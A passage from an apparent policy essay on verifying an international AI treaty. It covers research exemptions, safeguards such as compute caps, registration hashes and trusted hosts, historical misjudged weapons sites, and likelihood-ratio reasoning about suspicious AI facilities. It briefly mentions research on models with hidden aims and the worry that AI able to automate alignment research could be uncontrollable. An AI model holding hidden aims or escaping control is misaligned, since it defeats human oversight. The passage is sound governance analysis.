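Most tests would probably remain legal, because questioning an existing model does not improve how anyone trains the next one. The boundary is less clear when testers develop better ways to get good answers from a model, since MIRI's commentary counts improvements in inference as restricted progress. Studies of models with hidden aims could continue if they used existing training methods. But OpenAI's 2022 method for training models to follow instructions would be a strong candidate for prohibition if someone invented it while the agreement was in force.

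This is awkward because ending the agreement depends partly on alignment research. MIRI suggests that states might lift the restrictions once the field has solved alignment problems for years. MIRI could reply that work outside the restricted categories stays legal and that researchers can ask the international body for a ruling. But a scientist who needs a ruling before every unusual experiment may choose an easier subject, and the body could change the categories later.

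MIRI has a stronger case for rejecting a broad exemption for automating alignment research, which some AI companies hope to do. MIRI objects that the systems able to do this research might themselves be uncontrollable. The exemption would also permit much of what a treaty forbids, because an AI that can invent and test ways to train safer models can probably invent ways to train stronger ones too.

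The commentary cites precedents in law and professional custom. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. Nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. The US government has also put secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

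Asilomar is the more useful model for a safety exemption because the scientists sorted experiments by hazard, without having to judge each other's motives. It is weak evidence about enforcement, though, because the participants wanted the rules and were not hiding work from a rival army.

Article IX, on verification, also asks each state to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Such a system would be useful after a case like the cryptographic findings. It would need some protection for honest reporters, because otherwise a company that accidentally discovered a prohibited training method might find it safer to delete the evidence.

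### Safeguards against abuse

An exemption is safer if researchers have to accept conditions that a weapons programme would find inconvenient.

| Condition | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation | Large training runs that pose as research | Weapons work may need less computation than safety work |
| Registration in advance | Inventing a protective purpose afterwards | Some discoveries are accidental |
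| Approved methods | Hiding a new training technique | Safety research often needs one |
| Outside host | Keeping a dangerous model for later use | Rivals must agree on a host they trust |
| Shared results | Turning defensive work into a secret advantage | Some results are themselves attacks |

Caps are the closest equivalent to the chemical limits, and they do not transfer well. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token, so one model took about

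6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The defence ministry's fine-tuning run took 10^21 FLOP. A compute cap that allowed the safety experiment would also allow about 23 military runs of that size, so a cap could not stop the ministry's run without also ruling out the experiment. MIRI's draft would allow a run as large as the experiment, but only with approval and monitoring.

The draft would also let inspectors restrict these medium-sized runs to a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would then be evidence of prohibited research. This suits companies training ordinary products with established techniques, but it is nearly the opposite of what safety research needs, because an experiment may be meant to test whether a new method works.

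Registration in advance is more promising. A laboratory could record which model it will use, what it will add, who will have access and when it will delete the result. If it doesn't want rivals to see the plan, it could publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. If accused, it could reveal the text, and anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the plan had not changed.

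If the United States had registered Clear Vision this way in 1997, it could have shown in 2001 that it had described the bomblet tests as defensive from the start. Registration would not have answered the legal objection to building a bomb. A state could also register an innocent plan and carry out a different one, so registration must be combined with some inspection of the work itself.

Researchers could create and study a dangerous model at an outside data centre that prevented them from removing its weights. Scher and Thiergart discuss data centres that all parties trust to run sensitive work without leaking it. They also describe protected areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved. Hosting the work this way would limit what happens to the model, which matters more than the researchers' stated reasons for creating it.

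Existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined state, and tests of AI systems are still immature. A host could confirm that the right model answered the questions without knowing whether the questions were good. Governments might also refuse to bring their strongest models, especially military ones. MIRI instead proposes placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. This avoids moving the models but exposes more of the organisation.

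In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's models and shared some of the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse. Competitors can therefore examine each other's products and publish unwelcome findings. The exercise is weaker evidence about rival governments, because the two companies were in the same country and chose to cooperate.

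For most tests, combining registration with an outside host seems best. Researchers could share a summary with every treaty member and keep functional attacks inside the host until defenders had repaired the affected systems. This works less well for alignment methods, because a researcher can remember a useful training technique after the weights are gone.

### The cost of a narrow exemption

A narrow exemption does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody knows what a cancelled experiment would have found. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. If a treaty had forbidden the tests, the companies would have had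 less reason to move up the date.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself, because mathematics will not stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction between disclosure and discovery does not depend on her financial interest.

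One of the Reuters sources said the reported pause lost Anthropic nearly two months of work, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted in Geo News that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could carry on freely.

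That objection is strong against an American rule but weaker against a treaty that also binds China. Enforcing a treaty would still require detecting people doing mathematics with AI, which may look like any other inference. According to VandeHei, the laboratories had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, negotiators might allow small searches for weaknesses and require registration for the large computation needed to turn one into a working attack. This approach would stop working as attacks came to require less computation.

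OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide who does this work and who sees the results. He called encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. That interest is also a reason for outside oversight. If a government can exempt its own intelligence agency while stopping independent researchers, it may reduce the number of defenders without reducing the number of attackers.

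Slow approval can have the same effect as refusal. The chemical treaty's 180-day notice period suits a laboratory that will last for decades. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the same period applied to AI testing, a safety team that asked to test Fable 5 on launch day would have had to wait until after Fable 5.2 had replaced it.

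## Civilian and weapons facilities that were misjudged

Whether a treaty relies on purpose, declarations or exemptions, someone eventually has to judge a suspicious site on incomplete evidence. Governments have raised false alarms over a ship, a medicine factory, some tunnels and some metal tubes. They have also missed weapons work at an animal-feed plant and in a biotechnology industry, and failed to foresee a nuclear test that used a research reactor. Inquiries, inspectors' reports and officials' recollections explain many of these mistakes.

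### A ship and some tunnels that inspectors could search

In late July 1993, American officials received intelligence that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, the suspected cargo was thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) excerpts a later interview in which John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the State Department, recalled that his colleagues thought the intelligence was "solid gold" and that it went straight to the White House.

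Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container listed on the ship's manifest, bound for Iran, but couldn't open it because the containers stood too close together. The manifest supported the intelligence about the container and its destination, which made the untested claim about the chemicals easier to believe.

China denied the accusation and at first refused a search. American warships and aircraft tracked the Yinhe until China agreed to a joint inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. The inspectors opened the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then checked the rest of the ship's 600 containers and found none of the chemicals.

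Tkacik never learned whether someone had deliberately misled the Americans or the cargo had simply missed the ship. He thought the United States had plenty of evidence of other Chinese arms sales to Iran, but Chinese officials kept citing the Yinhe to dismiss American intelligence. The false alarm made it harder to pursue better-founded complaints.

Five years later, a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri raised suspicions that North Korea was breaking the 1994 Agreed Framework, which barred it from building new plutonium-producing reactors. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* describes reports of a dam, high-voltage wire and a large military guard. A South Korean politician inferred that the site would hold reactors and a plant for extracting plutonium, and would eventually supply eight to ten bombs a year.

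North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million to allow a visit. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the country accepted food aid instead and received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, after the visit. The Arms Control Association reported that the US government insisted the food was purely humanitarian.

In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans measured and filmed the tunnels. The State Department's report, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), found that almost all of them were bare rock and that nobody seemed to have ever installed equipment there. Their size and layout were also unsuitable for a reactor of the North Korean type.

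The visit ruled out a hidden reactor but could not show what North Korea had planned. A State Department spokesman acknowledged that construction had not reached the stage when builders would bring in reactor equipment (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). Substantial changes could still have made the site usable. A second visit a year later again found no nuclear facility. The episode took months of diplomacy and perhaps some of the food aid, but bombing the site would have been far worse.

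### The soil sample from Khartoum

In August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa plant in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. American officials said the plant was making EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX.

The officials' physical evidence was one soil sample from near the plant. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the sample was supposedly collected two months before the attack and that a laboratory analysed it a month later. Officials released so little about the analysis that other chemists could not check it.

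A positive result from a single sample has several possible explanations. The laboratory may have mistaken a similar compound for EMPTA, or someone may have contaminated or mislabelled the soil. Testing a second sample at a different laboratory would have made these mistakes less likely. Even a correct result would not have shown that the factory made the chemical, which could have come from elsewhere.

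Al-Shifa made medicines, and nobody has published good evidence that it also made weapons. The strike killed a watchman and deprived a poor country of a major supplier of drugs. Sudan asked the United Nations to investigate, but the United States opposed an investigation. In 1999, after the owner sued, the US government unfroze his bank accounts but did not withdraw its accusation. The case is less clear-cut than the Yinhe because no independent inspection settled it and the missiles destroyed much of the evidence.

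### Iraq's tubes and trailers

In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In a June 2001 document quoted in Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the CIA said the tubes' dimensions matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for small artillery rockets.

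Everyone agreed that Iraq's aluminum tubes could be made into centrifuges, but the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry's 2005 report, explains why this did not show their intended use. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army weapons specialists told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

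The quantity was also odd for a nuclear programme, and easier to explain as a large order for rockets. The tubes made such poor centrifuges that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to produce one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run.

Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, which did look suspicious. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that engineers had tightened the specifications because the rockets were inaccurate. They were under pressure from a demanding boss and had not worked out what was causing the inaccuracy.

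The belief that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories came mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him but would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 of his reports and did not try to establish whether he was reliable. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the vehicles used, analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

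In spring 2003, after the American-led invasion of Iraq, soldiers found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes. Curveball identified some of the components from photographs. In a paper available from FAS, the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency cited this identification as support for his account that the tanks came from a factory he had named. A CIA document attributed the differences between the trailers and his description to a later design. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen and could not have been part of a weapons programme. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

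The WMD Commission considered the tubes and the supposed mobile factories the most important and alarming parts of the October 2002 intelligence estimate, which preceded the war by five months. American leaders had other reasons for invading, so it is hard to say how much of the war's harm resulted from these errors. But the errors helped justify the war as a response to weapons that Iraq did not have.

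### How purchases exposed Al Hakam

Iraq had hidden a real weapons plant a decade earlier. After the 1991 Gulf War, it declared a desert site called Al Hakam. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*, Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that the site produced protein for chicken feed and a bacterium that kills crop pests.

Visits to the site did not immediately disprove this. CBW Events describes a 1994 internal inspection report that concluded Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons. The report also cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura. Some inspectors on the team were furious.

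Inspectors made more progress by comparing what Iraq had bought with what it could have used. In 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, and it said these were for hospital tests. The inspectors' report, published by the United Nations (1995), gives the hospitals' total consumption as less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them at least

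39,000 ÷ 200 = 195 years,

although the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five.

The packaging also didn't fit hospital use. Hospitals normally buy packs of up to a kilogram because the media spoil quickly once a pack is opened, but Iraq's had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals used most and included types suitable for growing anthrax. Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq claimed that rioters had destroyed the other 17 tonnes, along with the records, and admitted that it had "recreated" documents it had earlier offered as proof.

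The building and the import records were weaker evidence. The animal house had air filters suited to work with infectious agents, which Iraq said were there to stop animal diseases from spreading. Iraq had also lied on an import certificate about where a fermenter was going. A company might buy unnecessary filters, and a state under sanctions might lie about a harmless import, but neither possibility explained why there was a 195-year supply of growth media.

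On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that Iraq soon admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. Iraq had also used the Daura plant for the weapons programme while the plant was still making vaccines.

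Iraq made its first admission in response to the accounting, before Kamel defected, but his defection exposed much more of the programme. Inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. Iraq had kept the plant for five years after the war, and several people told the Iraq Survey Group that the plant's pesticide work during that time was a cover for preserving the equipment.

### Soviet weapons work inside a real industry

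The Soviet Union established Biopreparat, a biotechnology organisation that did real civilian work, in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it was responsible for most Soviet biotechnology production by the 1980s, and its staff split their time about evenly between new weapons and cures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under various civilian covers.

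Even some senior scientists did not know the purpose of the laboratories they joined. In 1974 Vladimir Pasechnik accepted an offer to run a laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 researchers. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he expected to do basic research and realised the laboratory's real purpose only once it was running. If an inspector had interviewed him in the first year, Pasechnik might have honestly given a wrong answer about that purpose.

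Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and reported that the programme was ten times larger than Western experts had thought. American and British specialists toured four sites in 1991. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* says they found clean laboratories, sterilised production equipment and officials who denied everything. But *Planning a Plague* notes that they also saw aerosol chambers, where scientists can test how germs spread through the air. The chambers were much harder to hide than a bacterial culture.

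Another defector, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director until 1992, told the US Congress that it employed over half of the weapons programme's staff (Alibek, 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). By 1992 the Soviet Union and Russia had violated the treaty for nearly two decades. Better information did not lead to prompt action either. The American and British governments held back from publicly accusing the Soviet Union, partly because they needed its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for negotiations on missiles and conventional forces.

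### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term for blasts meant for jobs such as mining. As Abraham and Ramana point out, there is no inherent technical difference between such an explosion and a weapons test.

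Canada had known since 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device and that India claimed the right to any peaceful use, including explosives, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American cable by Schneider (1974), reports that in 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first bomb and explain the shortage as scrap or processing losses.

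American intelligence still failed to predict the test. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* summarises an official review, which found that each agency had assumed another was collecting the hard evidence. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and supplier countries agreed on stricter export rules. India maintained that it had kept its promise. Better surveillance might have given earlier warning of the explosion, but it could not have resolved the dispute over what "peaceful" meant.

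### Why similar mistakes recur

Before 1991 American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes, partly because Iraq deceived them, so in 2002 they were determined not to be fooled again. When Iraq said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts dismissed this as a cover story. The WMD Commission thought their initial suspicion was reasonable, but found that they had come to treat even evidence against their theory as support for it.

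This belief affected even the Department of Energy, which was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts later admitted that the department hadn't wanted to say otherwise before the war. The department also based its view partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The documents behind those reports were forgeries, which nuclear inspectors recognised as soon as they examined them, partly because one gave a date as a Wednesday when it was a Friday.

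Secrecy is weak evidence of guilt when a government keeps nearly everything secret. The former American diplomat Quinones pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that North Korea put many kinds of facilities underground, as he had seen on his visits. Al Hakam's secrecy was more revealing because Iraq said the plant was to be one of the world's largest of its kind, yet could not produce a single public announcement about it.

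Sources may also have reasons to mislead. Quinones believed that intelligence officials had leaked the tunnel story to influence American policy. In 2002 an Iraqi exile group introduced American officials to a man who seemed to confirm Curveball's account of mobile laboratories. Officials soon judged him a fabricator and issued a warning, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate. Unreliable reports can therefore seem to confirm one another.

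People were also misled by real civilian work when they checked only whether a site did what its owner said. Daura did make vaccines, and Biopreparat did make medicines. Someone who confirms such work learns little about what else the same staff and equipment are doing.

### What corrected the errors

| Case | What brought out the truth | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | A search of the ship | Six weeks |
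| Kumchang-ri | A visit | Nine months after the first press reports |
| Iraq's tubes | A search of the country after the invasion | More than three years |
| Al Hakam | Purchase records, then a defection | Four years after Iraq declared it |
| Biopreparat | Defections | Sixteen years until the first |
| CIRUS | India's own test | Six years after Canada's first suspicions |
| Al-Shifa | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |

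Access let inspectors settle questions quickly when they were looking for something large or knew which container to open. It could also have corrected the error about the tubes sooner. Nuclear inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and concluded before the invasion that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the CIA did not change its assessment.

Material accounting has a more mixed record. Missing growth media helped expose Al Hakam in 1995, but missing weapons contributed to the false alarm in 2002. The Arms Control Association notes that inspectors found no evidence of existing stockpiles before the invasion but could not account for some old chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 without inspectors present, and could not prove how much. It had also lied about the destruction, for example by claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles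 when it had destroyed 83, to hide its ability to make engines for them. A gap in the accounts needs explaining, but the missing items may no longer exist.

Defectors produced both the best and the worst evidence. Pasechnik had run one of the laboratories he described, and the visits that followed supported parts of his account. Curveball also gave convincing technical details, but American agencies relied on him without being able to question him properly.

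### Why these cases give no error rate

These four false alarms and three missed violations are not evidence that governments make the two errors about equally often, because people remember these cases for their consequences or for the inquiries that followed. Correct judgments, such as an analyst's decision to ignore a civilian fertiliser plant, are rarely written up.

The sample also leaves out violations that were never discovered. A false accusation tends to prompt a search that may expose the error within weeks, but a missed violation can stay secret for decades or forever. Missing three violations would be a terrible record out of six, but a good one out of 300.

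A better study would start with a complete list of sites. In 1995 United Nations inspectors were monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including universities, breweries and dairies, and knew that five had played a significant role in the weapons programme. If analysts had recorded a judgement about each site in advance, comparing those judgements with later findings would have shown how often they mistook civilian sites for weapons sites and how often they made the opposite error. The result would still apply only to biological sites in a country under unusually intrusive inspection.

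### Which lessons apply to AI

The accounting that exposed Al Hakam could work for AI chips. Suppose sales records show that a state bought 50,000 chips, but its declared data centres hold only 35,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the missing 15,000 would draw 21 megawatts if they all ran in one place, and inspectors could look for a building with that much power. The state might answer that it had scrapped the chips, so a treaty should require inspectors to witness their disposal. Otherwise an honest state might be unable to prove that the chips were gone, just as Iraq in 2002 could not prove that it no longer had banned weapons.

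The number of chips a company has is weaker evidence of their purpose than the amount of growth media was in Iraq, because Iraqi hospitals needed a fairly predictable amount, whereas a chatbot company can always use more chips. A count could also miss the few chips needed for fine-tuning.

A visit could disprove a claim that an empty building contains a large computing cluster, much as a visit settled the question at Kumchang-ri. It would reveal much less about past work, because soil samples would not show what a data centre had been used for. The operator could also delete a model before inspectors were let in, far more easily than the Soviet laboratories could remove their aerosol chambers.

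The evidence therefore has to exist before anyone makes an accusation. Before the United States confronted China about the Yinhe, the CIA worried that a warning would give China time to remove the suspected chemicals. This is another reason to prefer permanent instruments to occasional visits, provided the operator cannot erase their records.

Those records would need independent checks as well. A single power reading that resembles a prohibited training run raises some of the same doubts as the soil from Khartoum. A leaked file could be as false as the Niger documents, and a forger using a language model would probably avoid errors like the wrong weekday in those documents. Inspectors could ask for a second measurement and compare the file with chip purchases or staff interviews before a government acted on either.

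India's test raises a problem that monitoring instruments cannot solve. If an AI treaty permits "defensive" or "safety" research without defining those terms, a state can openly do work the treaty was meant to prevent and claim that it has complied.

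## Inferring a prohibited purpose from circumstantial evidence

If a state can call weapons work "defensive" or "safety" research, inspectors cannot rely on the label. They have to infer the purpose from circumstantial indicators, which are facts that make a prohibited purpose more likely without proving it. For example, most drug companies don't have a military guard outside their data centres, but some might for innocent reasons, so a guard's presence justifies little more than further questions.

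### How nuclear inspectors judge a whole state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, has long experience of combining such facts. Its inspectors used to concentrate on whether a state's declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use. In a set of training slides, *The Process of Drawing Safeguards Conclusions*, Stevens (2011) points out that this approach assumed states declared everything and could not stop them from building secret facilities. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 exposed this weakness.

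The agency now evaluates each state's nuclear activities as a whole. According to Stevens, evaluators ask whether the information about a programme is consistent and complete, and whether they know enough to draw a conclusion.

Most of the information that IAEA evaluators use comes from the states themselves and from inspections. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) reports about 700,000 accounting entries a year from states. Evaluators also use scientific papers, trade data, satellite images, reports of refused nuclear purchases and tips from other governments.

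IAEA evaluators look for contradictions. If one state declares joint research with another, the partner's declaration should mention it too. Some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so evaluators can compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a database of its radiotherapy centres. If particles from a site don't match the declared work, staff check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination before they draw any conclusion. The IAEA does not act on any single piece of information without thorough analysis, and several levels of staff review each evaluation to reduce bias.

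Evaluators work out the routes a country could technically take to a bomb and plan checks on each one, rather than starting with a guess about what its government wants. For AI, the routes to a prohibited model might include training it in a large cluster, fine-tuning an existing model, renting chips abroad and stealing weights. Inspectors could ask what evidence each route would leave without first deciding whether the government was hostile.

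Some governments worried that judging a state as a whole could mean judging it by its reputation. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), from a Vienna research centre, describes parts of the debate as toxic and mentions challenges to the IAEA's objectivity. The IAEA responded with a closed list of six factors, including technical capabilities and cooperation with inspectors, that it applies to every state. Anyone can check whether a report was late or an inspector's visa took months, but deciding how much that matters still requires judgment.

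The IAEA can also express doubt without making an accusation. Its *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the strongest finding for a state is that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the agency has found nothing wrong but is still evaluating whether the state has undeclared material, it concludes only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, of 137 states eligible for the stronger finding, 75 received it and 61 the weaker one.

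### Whether a facility fits its declared purpose

Inspectors can apply the same consistency test to a single building by asking whether its size, staff, purchases and output fit what its owner says it does. This extends the "types and quantities" test beyond chemicals.

Suppose the drug company in the shared data centre rents 5,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour. Over a year that costs

5,000 × $3 × 8,760 ≈ $131 million.

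A company that spends heavily on screening for medicines should employ chemists and biologists as well as programmers. It should also buy samples of its best candidates, pay laboratories to test them, and eventually apply for patents or clinical trials. If it has 12 employees, none of them a chemist, and has not ordered a compound in three years, its declaration that it is screening for medicines is hard to believe.

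A mismatch between a company's declared work and what inspectors find would not show what the company is doing. It might be training a weapons model, or a chatbot that it wants to hide from competitors. A good match can also mislead. Biopreparat made real medicines while secretly developing biological weapons for the Soviet Union. Inspectors therefore also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the staff and chips.

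Employees can help reveal a prohibited purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the declared number of staff is normal for the work and whether each person knows what the job requires. Engineers could also read the part of the declaration about their own project and report anything false, even if they don't know that it conceals a violation.

### Seven indicators and their innocent explanations

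None of the likely indicators for AI is unique to prohibited work.

| Indicator | How an innocent facility could produce it | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Protecting weights, methods and customers' data from thieves | Hiding things that companies normally advertise, such as having a product |
| Military staff or funding | Veterans in civilian jobs; contracts for logistics or medical records | Staff on loan from a weapons laboratory |
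| Hardened site | Protection from storms, theft or sabotage; a cheap disused bunker | Protection far beyond the value of the contents |
| Computing with no matching product or revenue | Years of research before the first sale | No investors, customers or planned product |
| Specialised weapons data | Safety tests, filters, vaccines or detectors | Data on manufacture and delivery, with no registered test |
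| Researchers who stop publishing | A new employer's rules, or a commercially valuable method | A whole speciality falling silent at once |
| Unusual procurement | Shortages, bulk discounts or attempts to get round export controls | A false buyer and equipment with few civilian uses |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. The same inference would often be wrong for AI, because developers have other reasons for secrecy. OpenAI, for example, gave almost no technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety.

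Missing revenue is similarly ambiguous as evidence of a prohibited purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee found that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were sustaining leading Chinese developers through heavy losses. A Chinese company with far more chips than its sales could pay for may therefore be following an ordinary, if expensive, commercial strategy.

### How much one indicator proves

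The strength of an indicator depends on how much more common it is at prohibited facilities than at permitted ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = (share of prohibited facilities with the indicator) ÷ (share of permitted facilities with it).

If an indicator appears at 80% of prohibited facilities and 16% of permitted ones, its likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.16 = 5. A ratio of 1 means the indicator is useless, because it is equally common in both groups.

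That sounds like strong evidence. But imagine a country with 200 facilities, of which 4 are prohibited and 196 permitted. On average, inspectors would flag

- 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 prohibited facilities, and
- 0.16 × 196 ≈ 31.4 permitted ones.

They would flag about 35 facilities, and only about 9% of those (3.2 ÷ 34.6) would be guilty, because innocent facilities far outnumber guilty ones to begin with.

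The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before anyone looks, the odds that a facility is prohibited are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%, as before.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If 20 of the 200 facilities were prohibited, 36% of the flagged ones would be prohibited; if only one were, the figure would be about 2.5%. Two governments can therefore agree on every fact about a building and still disagree about whether it is suspicious, because one already thought the other side was cheating.

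Nobody has measured these percentages for AI facilities, but the arithmetic is still useful for checking an argument. An analyst who says secrecy points to a weapons programme should also estimate how many ordinary AI companies are just as secretive.

### What a second indicator adds

Suppose inspectors find a second indicator that also appears at 80% of prohibited facilities and 16% of permitted ones. If it is independent of the first within each group, they can multiply the ratios. The odds become

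(5 × 5) to 49 = 25 to 49, or about 34%.

Only about 5 innocent facilities would now have both indicators. But more violations would go undetected, because on average only 2.6 of the 4 prohibited facilities would have both.

Indicators are often related, though. Military funders commonly require secrecy, so a permitted laboratory with an army contract is likely to be secretive as well. Say that, among facilities with military funding, 90% of the prohibited ones and 75% of the permitted ones are secretive. Secrecy then adds a ratio of only 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and the odds become

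(5 × 1.2) to 49 = 6 to 49, or about 11%.

If every military-funded facility were secretive, learning that one of them was secretive would not change its probability of guilt, even though secrecy could still have a likelihood ratio of 5 across all 200 facilities. An analyst who ignored the connection between military funding and secrecy would report a 34% chance of guilt when the evidence supported 11%.

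Inspectors should look for evidence with different causes. A power reading and an employee's testimony are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two reports from one informant. Similarly, a hardened site, a military guard and a missing website should not count as three separate warnings, because all three may result from a single army contract.

### Why the usual indicators are weak for AI

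China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, people and facilities. A military link is therefore weaker evidence of a prohibited purpose there than in a country that keeps civilian and military work apart. If 90% of prohibited facilities and 60% of permitted ones had such a link, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. In the example with 200 facilities, finding a link would raise the probability that a facility is prohibited from 2% to 3%.

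A Chinese inspector would have a similar problem in the United States. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An inspector who treated military funding as a sign of prohibited work would have flagged four of the leading American developers. The value of a contract is a poor guide to its purpose, so inspectors would need to see what each company had agreed to deliver.

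Commercial secrecy hides the evidence that could settle such questions. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers opt out of having any of their data stored, so missing query logs may reflect a privacy setting rather than a cover-up. Daley warns that rivals could also learn from the facts that inspectors would use as indicators, so an honest laboratory has good reason to conceal them. The more common concealment is among honest laboratories, the weaker it is as evidence of guilt.

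### The allegations about DeepSeek

American accusations against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek show how these difficulties combine. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official, whose interview appears in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, spoke anonymously and made several specific claims:

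- Procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times.
- DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutions.
- It shared information about its users with Chinese surveillance authorities.
- It had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted American chips.

Reuters could not verify the procurement data. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and two Chinese ministries did not respond. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek also had some H100s bought after the United States banned their sale to China.

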